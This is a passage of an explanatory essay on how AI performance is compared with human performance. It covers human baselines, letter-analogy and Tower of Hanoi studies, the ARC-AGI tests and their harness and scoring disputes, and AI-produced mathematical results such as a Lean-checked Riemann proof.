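People and models can also be prepared differently for a test. An earlier study found that people did better than models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, in which a verb has to agree with a distant noun. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had seen.

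Another difference is how much a model may write before it answers. Many people can multiply two long numbers on paper but not in their heads, and writing out a chain of thought helps a model in a similar way. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3 percent of the time without reasoning and 99.3 percent of the time with it. GPT-5.4 got one question wrong in all 100 attempts without reasoning and right in all 100 with it.

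Anyone who is sure that a model has a competence can excuse every failure by blaming the test. That explanation is more convincing if the model succeeds once someone removes the supposed obstacle, as happened in Lampinen's experiment.

### Bias in both directions

People show anthropomorphic bias when they credit a model with human qualities without enough evidence. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers who try to avoid this can fall into anthropocentric bias, which means holding models to human standards without a good reason. For example, they might treat every failure as proof that a model lacks an ability, or dismiss a success because the model achieved it in an unfamiliar way. Millière and Rathkopf call the second mistake mechanistic chauvinism.

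They argue instead that a model needs a general method, and use addition as an example. A model that looks up sums in a giant memorized table cannot really add, because it fails whenever a sum is missing. But a model with a general method can add, whether or not people use that method.

To counter both biases, Mitchell proposes treating AI as an "alien intelligence", meaning one that works through nonhuman mechanisms, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She argues that we lack adequate ways to measure it and suggests borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, since they also can't assume that their subjects think like human adults.

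This is a good reason to be careful with tests designed for people, but calling language models "alien" goes too far in some cases. Models learn from text that people wrote, and some make strikingly human mistakes, such as forgetting that the soup is not on the stove.

### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell recommends six principles for testing what machines can do:

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human traits in other things. A monkey that seems to be smiling in a photograph may be terrified.
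2. Be skeptical of explanations, including your own, and design control experiments to test the alternatives.
3. Vary the questions to see whether the ability survives changes that shouldn't matter.
4. Ask how the system produces its answers. Many children learn to count before they understand what the numbers mean.
5. Separate competence from performance. A baby who doesn't search for a hidden toy may know that it still exists but be unable to plan the search.
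6. Study the errors, and take results seriously when they fail to support your hypothesis.

Mitchell thinks that AI researchers largely neglect control experiments, and she illustrates the value of controls with a dispute about babies. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched a wooden circle with googly eyes try to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Nearly all the babies then reached for the triangle, which suggested that they preferred helpers.

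But in 2012 other researchers noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top and did not bounce when it was pushed down. They made new versions with the bouncing in different places, and the babies' preferences followed the bouncing. The first study's lead author replied in 2015 that the new scenes might have made it harder to see what the circle was trying to do. In 2024, researchers repeated the original experiment in 37 laboratories and found no significant preference for the helper.

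That argument took 17 years, and a language model is usually out of date much sooner. Critics of AI tests therefore often hear that their results no longer matter. Publishing the questions and control experiments helps because other researchers can repeat them on new models.

### Choosing the human baseline

To say that an AI system performs at or above human level, researchers need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people. Some tests meant to measure humanlike thinking don't have one. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 questions from each of nine well-known benchmarks, on subjects such as irony and moral judgment, and gave them to 117 people. On average, people agreed with the official answers only 69.7 percent of the time.

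In one benchmark, the task is to judge whether remarks are supportive. The official answer for "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is "unsupportive", but people rated the remark 69 out of 100 for supportiveness on average. A model with a perfect score would therefore disagree with most people about that remark. Some of the disagreement may come from the format, since Ying and colleagues had people move sliders instead of choosing an answer.

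Even when human scores are available, the result depends on which ones researchers use. Suppose an AI system scores 70 on a test, and ten people score 30, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65, 75, 85 and 95. The two with the highest scores are experts. If all ten people had twice as long, their average would rise from 60 to 74.

| Human baseline | Human score | The AI system is |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 60 | Above human |
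| Average person with twice the time | 74 | Below human |
| Average expert | 90 | Below human |
| Best person | 95 | Below human |

Even "above the average person" is uncertain here. With a sample of only ten people, the population average could easily be anywhere from about 45 to 75.

The right human baseline depends on the claim. The average person is a reasonable baseline for a claim about everyday reasoning, if the sample represents the population. To claim that AI has surpassed human ability in a field, researchers should compare it with the best people in that field, who should have access to their usual tools.

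Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, developers should state how many people took the test, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also describe the resources people could use and any differences between the human test and the AI system's. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with this standard. The reports gave many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few were missing from all three.

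Pay affects how hard people try. Lewis and Mitchell offered $7 for 20 to 30 minutes of letter puzzles, and Ying and colleagues paid $15 an hour. These are flat rates, so participants earn more per minute of effort by guessing than by thinking carefully. Lewis and Mitchell warned people that they would not be paid if they failed two attention checks. Such checks catch people who aren't reading the questions, but they may miss people who read them and give up quickly.

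The AI system's score also depends on choices that researchers make. A model that solves a problem in 20 percent of attempts has an 89 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, because 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> is about 0.89. It would be unfair to compare that 89 percent with the success rate of people who had one attempt each. Researchers may also try several prompts and report only the best score, or change the harness, the software that controls what a model sees and may do.

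### Analogies in altered alphabets

In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 outperformed the average of 57 college students on most types of letter puzzle, such as "If abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become?" Critics suspected that GPT-3 had seen similar puzzles in its training data, so Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, and later Lewis and Mitchell changed the order of the alphabet in their puzzles.

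In one of Lewis and Mitchell's alphabets, b and u swap places. If aucd becomes auce, then qrst should become qrsb, because b now comes after t. Other alphabets use symbols instead of letters. People did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the ordinary one, but the models did much worse with the altered ones. Across all the alphabets, people solved 75 percent of the simplest problems and GPT-4 solved 45 percent. On the hardest problems, people solved 26 percent and GPT-4 solved 20 percent.

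Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the models were bad at counting, not at analogies. They argued that to find the letter after t in an unfamiliar alphabet, a model has to work out t's position. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to find the letters' positions, it did about as well as people.

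This supports their explanation, but the experiment changed more than the ability to count. The ordinary version of GPT-4 had to give only an answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning first. Writing out the reasoning may alone account for some of the improvement.

Counting also can't easily explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They used grids of numbers with one number missing, such as:

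> 2 5 6
>
> 5 6 2
>
> 6 2 ?

Each row contains the same three numbers, so the answer is 5. On problems like this, GPT-4 did better than people when the missing number was always in the bottom right corner (81 percent correct versus 72 percent), but worse when it could be anywhere (48 percent versus 77 percent). GPT-4 could still identify where the gap was. A gap at the end may be easier for a language model because it only has to continue the text.

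Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave simple letter puzzles to adults, to children aged 7 to 9, and to models. These are some of the average scores:

| | Latin alphabet | Greek alphabet | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |

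GPT-4o scored higher than the children with the Latin alphabet but lower with symbols. Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models which letters or symbols came just before and after a given one. Claude 3.5 did this about equally well in all three alphabets, so trouble finding positions probably doesn't fully explain why its scores fell. But the researchers limited each model's answer to 10 tokens, which left no room to work through the problem, and this may have mattered more with unfamiliar symbols.

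The models in these experiments are now old, and difficulty with counting is a weaker explanation for newer models' errors. In the letter-counting experiment from 2026, two Claude models were right every time, even without reasoning. Small models have also improved at the ordinary puzzles. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that, after seeing two examples, two small open models largely solved puzzles in which the last letter moves forward by one. They had more trouble when the first letter moved back by one, which was also hard for the people and models that Stevenson and colleagues tested.

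Good results with the ordinary alphabet don't settle the dispute. A better test would give current reasoning models newly altered alphabets and let them reason at length, but not use code. If they did equally well with every alphabet, the earlier failures would look like limits of older models and of the way researchers tested them. If they still scored lower on the altered alphabets, difficulty with counting could no longer explain the drop.

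Both sides claimed too much about the older models. GPT-3's high scores depended partly on the familiar form of the puzzles, so they were weak evidence of a general ability to reason by analogy. The failures of GPT-3 and GPT-4 were weak evidence that they lacked it, because the models had to answer immediately.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that they could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and eight take 255.

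On easy puzzles, ordinary language models matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on moderately hard puzzles, but both kinds failed almost completely on the hardest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks but started to fail at around eight.

Two further results seemed especially damaging. As the puzzles got harder and neared the level at which the models failed, the models began to write less, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle also didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be facing fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

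A rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. His most serious objection was that the Apple researchers had marked models as failing when they didn't solve versions of a puzzle that have no solution. In the puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, and there is no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people.

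This was a mistake, but it doesn't explain all the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves.

Lawsen also argued that models ran out of tokens or cut their answers short. He estimated that each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks but not 13. But the models started to fail at about eight disks, which need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepted this and suggested that models were cutting their answers short. One had written that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. But *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that the failures in the Apple study also included broken rules and repeated positions, which stopping early would not cause.

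Small, unrelated mistakes could explain some of the collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right 99 percent of the time, however many disks there are, and can't correct its mistakes:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

The model's success rate collapses even though it is just as good at each move as before. This can't be the whole explanation, because the real models' error rates were not constant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before the 50th move with 12 disks.

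In his own experiment, Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 usually succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Writing a program avoids listing 32,767 moves, but it also changes the task. The puzzle is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have remembered the program. Lawsen acknowledges that he ran too few trials for a reliable statistical result.

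The Apple study is good evidence that the models it tested, all now old, were unreliable at carrying out long procedures in text. It is much weaker evidence of a fundamental barrier because, as the researchers acknowledge, the four kinds of puzzle cover only a narrow part of reasoning.

Shojaee and colleagues compared models with one another, not with people. A person who had to write out 255 moves without touching a disk or checking any move might also make a mistake. To find out whether the models did worse than people, researchers would have to give people the puzzles under the same conditions. Having people then repeat the puzzles with real disks would show how much those conditions mattered.

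## What did the ARC-AGI tests show about AI and human problem-solving?

The ARC-AGI tests avoid two problems with the Apple researchers' study, which used well-known puzzles and did not give them to people. The tests' designers try to make every puzzle new to the test-taker, and hundreds of people have tried the puzzles. François Chollet, an AI researcher, created the first test in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series.

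### Learning new skills efficiently

Chollet argued that intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills, rather than skill at a particular task. Suppose two people become equally skilled at a board game, one after 5 games and the other after 5,000. The first learned far more efficiently. By the same reasoning, a program that has played millions of games of Go could beat every human player without being more intelligent than they are.

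His first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 grid puzzles, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In this small invented example, each digit stands for a color and each dot for an empty square:

```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
before   after     before   after     before
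11...    .....     .5...    .5...     66..2
...33    ...33     .5.4.    .5...     6...2
...33    ...33     .5.4.    .5...     .....
2....    .....     .....    .....     .8888
```

The rule is to keep only the largest shape, so the answer contains only a row of four 8s. Another puzzle might require moving shapes as if they were falling, so remembering answers to earlier puzzles doesn't help.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's paper on its latest test, estimates that people need about 30 seconds for one of these puzzles. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), noted that language models' best scores had risen only from 0 percent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent, or 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing power. People averaged 64 percent on a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in an independent study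 of 1,729 participants recruited online.

The Foundation released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Each takes people about five minutes. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24 percent. In 2026 four teams passed 85 percent and the winner reached 91.25 percent, according to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

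### Right answers from the wrong rule

A model can produce a correct grid without finding the intended rule. In the example above, a model that reads the grids as digits could keep the shape with the highest digit. It would be right all three times, but it would fail on a puzzle in which the largest shape was made of 1s. People see colored squares, so they have no digits to compare.

Melanie Mitchell's group looked for such shortcuts using ConceptARC, a collection of simpler grid puzzles that each test a concept such as "inside" or "above". In a 2025 study, the group asked models for both the answer and the rule they used to find it. Some models matched people's accuracy when they received the grids as text, but their stated rules captured the intended concept much less often than people's did. When the models received the grids as pictures, their answers were much less accurate, though they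 still often stated a suitable rule and then failed to apply it.

Accuracy alone would therefore have overstated the models' reasoning with text and understated it with pictures. The rules the models stated are also imperfect evidence, since a model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 games instead of static puzzles. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 squares and has at least six levels. The player can press a few keys or click on a square, but isn't told the rules or the goal. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

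In the game cd82, for instance, one key turns a bucket and another pours paint. The player has to discover this, notice a small picture in the corner, and realize that the aim is to copy it. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game finished it. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 failed the game in the spring of 2026. By its sixth move, the model had identified both the turning and the pouring, but it never worked out that copying the picture required lining up the bucket before pouring.

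Models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated one game as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and wasted its moves as a result.

The Foundation brought members of the public to a testing center in San Francisco to find out how people play. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Each person had 90 minutes, usually enough for about nine games, and could try each game only once. Participants received at least $115 plus $5 for each game they solved. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, and the median successful one lasted 8.1 minutes. Failed attempts also tended to be shorter on the grid puzzles that Han-yu Wang analyzed.

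The Foundation often says that people can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. This is true partly because the Foundation revised or dropped games that did not meet this requirement. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, where individual players succeeded in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only 2 of 14 finished another.

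### How the score works

The Foundation scores an AI system by how many actions it takes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this formula for each level that the system completes:

> level score = (human actions / AI actions)<sup>2</sup>

If the human figure is 10 actions and the AI system takes 20, it scores (10/20)<sup>2</sup>, or 25 percent. If it takes 100, it scores 1 percent. Squaring sharply lowers the score of a system that tries moves at random until something works. A system that uses fewer actions than the human figure can score more than 100 percent on a level, up to the Foundation's cap of 115 percent.

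Later levels count for more, because they usually require the player to combine what earlier levels taught. The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third counts three times as much, and so on. With invented results for a game of five levels, the calculation looks like this:

| Level | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
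| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 100% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 5 |

The game score is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 4 + 0) / 15, or about 52 percent. The system matched people on three of the four levels it finished, but it lost a third of the available points by failing the last level.

Reports on ARC-AGI-3 give two different human baselines because the Foundation changed its rules. At the launch in March, the baseline for each level was the number of actions taken by the second-best player, and the cap was 100 percent. In April the Foundation switched to the median player, after finding that one player's lucky choice could distort the old baseline, and raised the cap to 115 percent. The new rules added about half a percentage point to scores at the time. They could add more for a system that plays well, so the launch scores are not strictly comparable with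 later ones.

The median also leaves out everyone who failed the level. If ten people try a level and four finish it, the baseline is the third-best result of those four. This makes the baseline harder to match than the average person's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

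### Nine months of scores

AI systems went from almost complete failure to near-perfect scores between March and September 2026. The "standard" column shows scores from the Foundation's own basic harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "adapter" column shows scores from a harness that uses the model provider's memory features.

| 2026 | Model | Standard | Adapter |
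|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Faisal (2026) reports the December figures in *ARC Prize 2026*. The Foundation also held a competition for open-source systems that run offline, and the best one scored 72.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

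According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. Both figures come from a run with the adapter, in which Astra scored 98.6 percent, so they do not describe its play in the standard harness.

The ARC Prize Foundation now reports that the best models, once they understand how a game works, generally need about as few actions as people do. The Foundation had not expected this. In August 2025, after an early trial of the games, it wrote that people and AI differed clearly in how efficiently they used actions. Before the launch, it predicted that this difference would last, because even an AI system that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person. That is still true of systems that search by brute force.

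Counting actions doesn't measure the thinking between them, though. A model can write thousands of tokens before each move without losing points. People had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game, and their bonus depended on finishing, so they had little reason to think hard instead of pressing a key to see what happened. Some of Astra's advantage may come from this difference. The Foundation could test this by giving people more time and paying them extra for saving actions.

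People look more efficient, however, when efficiency is measured by cost. The 99.9 percent run cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the Foundation paid people roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. This comparison could soon be outdated because the price of running a model depends on its provider and can fall quickly.

### The harness dispute

OpenAI published its objection to the standard harness on July 29, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. The company found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, Sol also lost access to its oldest moves.

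OpenAI changed two settings. One preserved the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarized old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and Sol wrote a sixth as many tokens.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this 38.3 percent with Claude Opus 5's 30.2 percent. The comparison does not show that Sol was ahead, because the Foundation takes its official scores from private games, which it made harder than the public ones.

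The Foundation had good reason to be wary of special harnesses, because they can contain human knowledge about how to solve particular games. The score then partly measures the skill of whoever built the harness. Before the launch, the Foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on other games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game and left it at 0 on another.

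Retaining a model's reasoning is different, because it adds no knowledge about the games. Chollet accepted this distinction. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but said general settings available to every customer were fair, as long as testers reported the settings and the cost. The Foundation now publishes both kinds of score.

The adapter seems fairer for comparing AI with people, because someone playing cd82 remembers why she turned the bucket a moment ago. Playing in the standard harness is more like having amnesia and a notebook, and nobody tested people that way. The standard harness is useful for comparing models with one another because every model faces the same conditions. The Foundation also thinks a truly general AI system should be able to cope with this harness.

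The choice of harness affected Astra's results more than the amount of reasoning did. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to "none". In the standard harness, it scored 35.2 percent at that setting and 62.7 percent at the highest one. Much of Astra's apparent weakness in reasoning was therefore due to a loss of memory between moves.

The Foundation tested Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code. For one maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for finding a path, fighting and predicting patrols. The Foundation treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no computer or scratch pad.

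### Training for the test

Practice is another way to raise a score without becoming better at learning new things. A developer could generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, so that little in the real test is new to it. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened with the grid puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The prompt had not mentioned ARC-AGI or said which color each number stood for, so the model had probably learned the colors from ARC-AGI material in its training data.

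A system can score well on ARC-AGI-1 through specialized practice. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a tiny model that learned only from ARC data, in a little over four hours of training and testing on one chip. It solved about 76 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, roughly what o3 had scored on a different set, but only 17 percent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

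*Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models handle rules outside their training. The researchers built new games with the Foundation's software and kept 17 of them private. The player draws a path across a grid from start to finish, and hidden rules determine which paths count. Scoring is similar to ARC-AGI-3's. On the first five levels of the private games, Claude Fable 5 did best with 36.4 out of 100, and GPT-6 Astra scored 27.6.

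This is far below Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, even in the standard harness. One would expect such a gap if Astra had practiced on games like the Foundation's, but the gap alone cannot show whether OpenAI trained Astra for the format, because it could have other causes. The Witness games may be harder, and they came with a different harness. The human figures also came from members of the research team who did not know the rules, not from the public.

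In a second experiment, Ning and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 written rules for eight other games. It scored 97.8, compared with 63.6 when it received only general advice of the same length, so it had more trouble finding the rules than following them. This fits the Foundation's observation that the best models play efficiently once they understand a game. A much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, improved only from 9.1 to 10.1, so it had trouble even when it was given the rules.

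The researchers then trained the smaller model on 22 Witness games. Its score on the private games, whose rules were not in the training set, rose from 2.1 to 5.4. It also improved by an average of 4.1 percentage points on four other tests of discovery, including one on decoding ciphers. These gains are small, but they suggest that practice in one format can teach a model something useful outside it, so a high score after such practice may reflect more than familiarity with the format.

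People also come to the testing center with practice, since many have played video games for years. *ARC-AGI-3* overstates the difference between models and people when it says that models' reasoning depends on what their training covered but that domain knowledge does not limit people's reasoning. People's reasoning also depends on what a problem is about, as in Wason's card task.

### Why parity is not general intelligence

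The Foundation says that by its measure of action efficiency, Astra "matched and surpassed human parity", but that Astra is not an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently. ARC-AGI-3 tests only a small part of that ability. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, whereas a person starting a new job has to cope with unclear aims and colleagues who change their minds.

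The Foundation said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so this is not moving the goalposts, though it might look like it. Its position is also consistent. If any general intelligence would pass the test, then failing it is evidence that a system is not one, but a system that passes is not necessarily a general intelligence. Treating a pass as proof would be the same mistake as turning over the 4 in Wason's task.

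Astra could match people in actions without learning the games as they do. It wrote its notes in a compressed code of its own, such as the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 referred to the colors of moving parts. Some people may keep track of a game in a similar way in their heads, but the Foundation recorded their moves, not their thoughts. Researchers could still use its public recordings to check whether people and models try the same things first, get stuck on the same levels, and make the same wrong guesses about the goal.

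According to Faisal, the Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. It is meant to test whether AI systems can come up with new ideas, not only apply known ones.

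## Has AI surpassed human thinking in mathematics, science and other work?

GPT-6 Astra completed most levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the median player, and Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Both look like cases of AI surpassing people, but they support different claims. The proof is a result that nobody had before. The game scores compare a model with a group of people on a fixed task. Neither tells an employer whether AI could take over a whole job. Each claim needs its own test:

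| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| An AI system produced a result that no person had | Check that the result is correct and new, and find out how much people contributed |
| An AI system beat a measured group on a set task | Give both the same task under similar conditions, and say who the people were |
| AI can replace people in open-ended work | Have it do the whole job, including deciding what to work on, and count the time people spend checking it |

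### Results that no person had

In the second half of 2026, AI systems settled hundreds of questions that mathematicians and computer scientists had been unable to answer. Two of the most surprising results concern how much work a computer must do to solve a problem.

One is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem gives a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false", and the task is to find out whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition is met. With *n* variables there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible settings, so each extra variable doubles the work of trying them all. Computer scientists had found faster methods, but each extra variable still multiplied the work by some fixed factor. The hypothesis was that this must be true of every method.

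In October, OpenAI's model found a method that does not. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gives its running time as roughly:

> e<sup>*n* / √(log *n*)</sup>

The divisor, √(log *n*), is about 2.1 for 100 variables and 3.7 for a million, and it grows without limit. Each extra variable therefore multiplies the work by a factor that approaches 1 as *n* grows.

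The other result concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers. AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying them. The method that students learn takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices, so doubling *n* makes the work 8 times as great. The lowest exponent anyone had found was about 2.37, with which doubling *n* makes the work 5.2 times as great. Zvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI's model lowered the exponent to 2.25 in October, which reduces that factor to 4.8, though nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI proved in November that no method can achieve a lower exponent, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, by The Random Archivist, lists the exact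 exponent among the results in nine papers that OpenAI released on November 24.

People contributed little to most of the October results beyond choosing the problems. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, usually with a single prompt telling it to solve the problem even if it was "open". According to Zvi, the model produced 722 papers in 372 groups of related results, using an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution. OpenAI later withdrew three of the papers, none of which came with a computer-checked proof.

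People might eventually have found some of the results that AI found first. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence used an internal Claude model to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson had co-written in 2009. He thinks people would very likely have proved it within some more years. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working without AI on a 900-page draft on the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI reports that he had shown it to other mathematicians months before Claude's proof appeared. The draft still had substantial gaps.

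### The Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for numbers greater than 1 is an endless sum:

> ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/4<sup>*s*</sup> + …

Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. He conjectured that all these other points have a real part of 1/2.

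The location of the zeros determines how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the estimate is about 78,628, an error of 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error up to a number *x* never grows much faster than the square root of *x*. A zero with a real part of 0.9 would mean that the error sometimes grows almost as fast as *x*<sup>0.9</sup>.

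One of OpenAI's October results was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in which the real part of every zero is below some fixed number less than 1. Earlier mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows.

Alpöge worked with Claude on the full hypothesis for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He steered the work toward certain approaches, and Claude proposed and developed arguments. One step uses a chain of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one mathematical setting to another. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested how long to make the chain. Alpöge admits that he knows some of the mathematics only to a limited extent and does not yet understand every argument in the proof.

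Claude evidently did more than carry out Alpöge's instructions, though most of the evidence about who did what comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz comparing Alpöge and Claude to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has not decided whether Alpöge should receive the prize. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying that the rules date from before AI.

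### What a proof checker certifies

No one could read 17 million lines of proof, so mathematicians relied on Lean to check them. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, uses basic logical axioms to check that each step follows from earlier ones. Like any software, the kernel can have bugs. But programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

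Lean's kernel checks that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the theorem means what people think it means. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone writing it in Lean mistakenly defined "prime" as any whole number greater than 1, the proof would be easy, because 4 is 2 + 2, 6 is 2 + 4, and so on. Lean would correctly accept this proof, but the actual conjecture would still be unproven.

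This was not a problem for the Riemann proof, because people had already written the hypothesis in Lean for Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes that work. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge and Claude had proved matched the Mathlib version. The checkers also compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the proof relied on no extra assumptions. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

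None of this shows what thinking, if any, led to the proof. The Lean check would have had the same result if Alpöge had written every line himself or if Claude had found the proof by trying steps at random.

The proof's length does not measure its depth either, because most of the original was unnecessary. Others have since shortened it to 300,000 lines, and in an extreme version to 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*.

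### New ideas or familiar ones?

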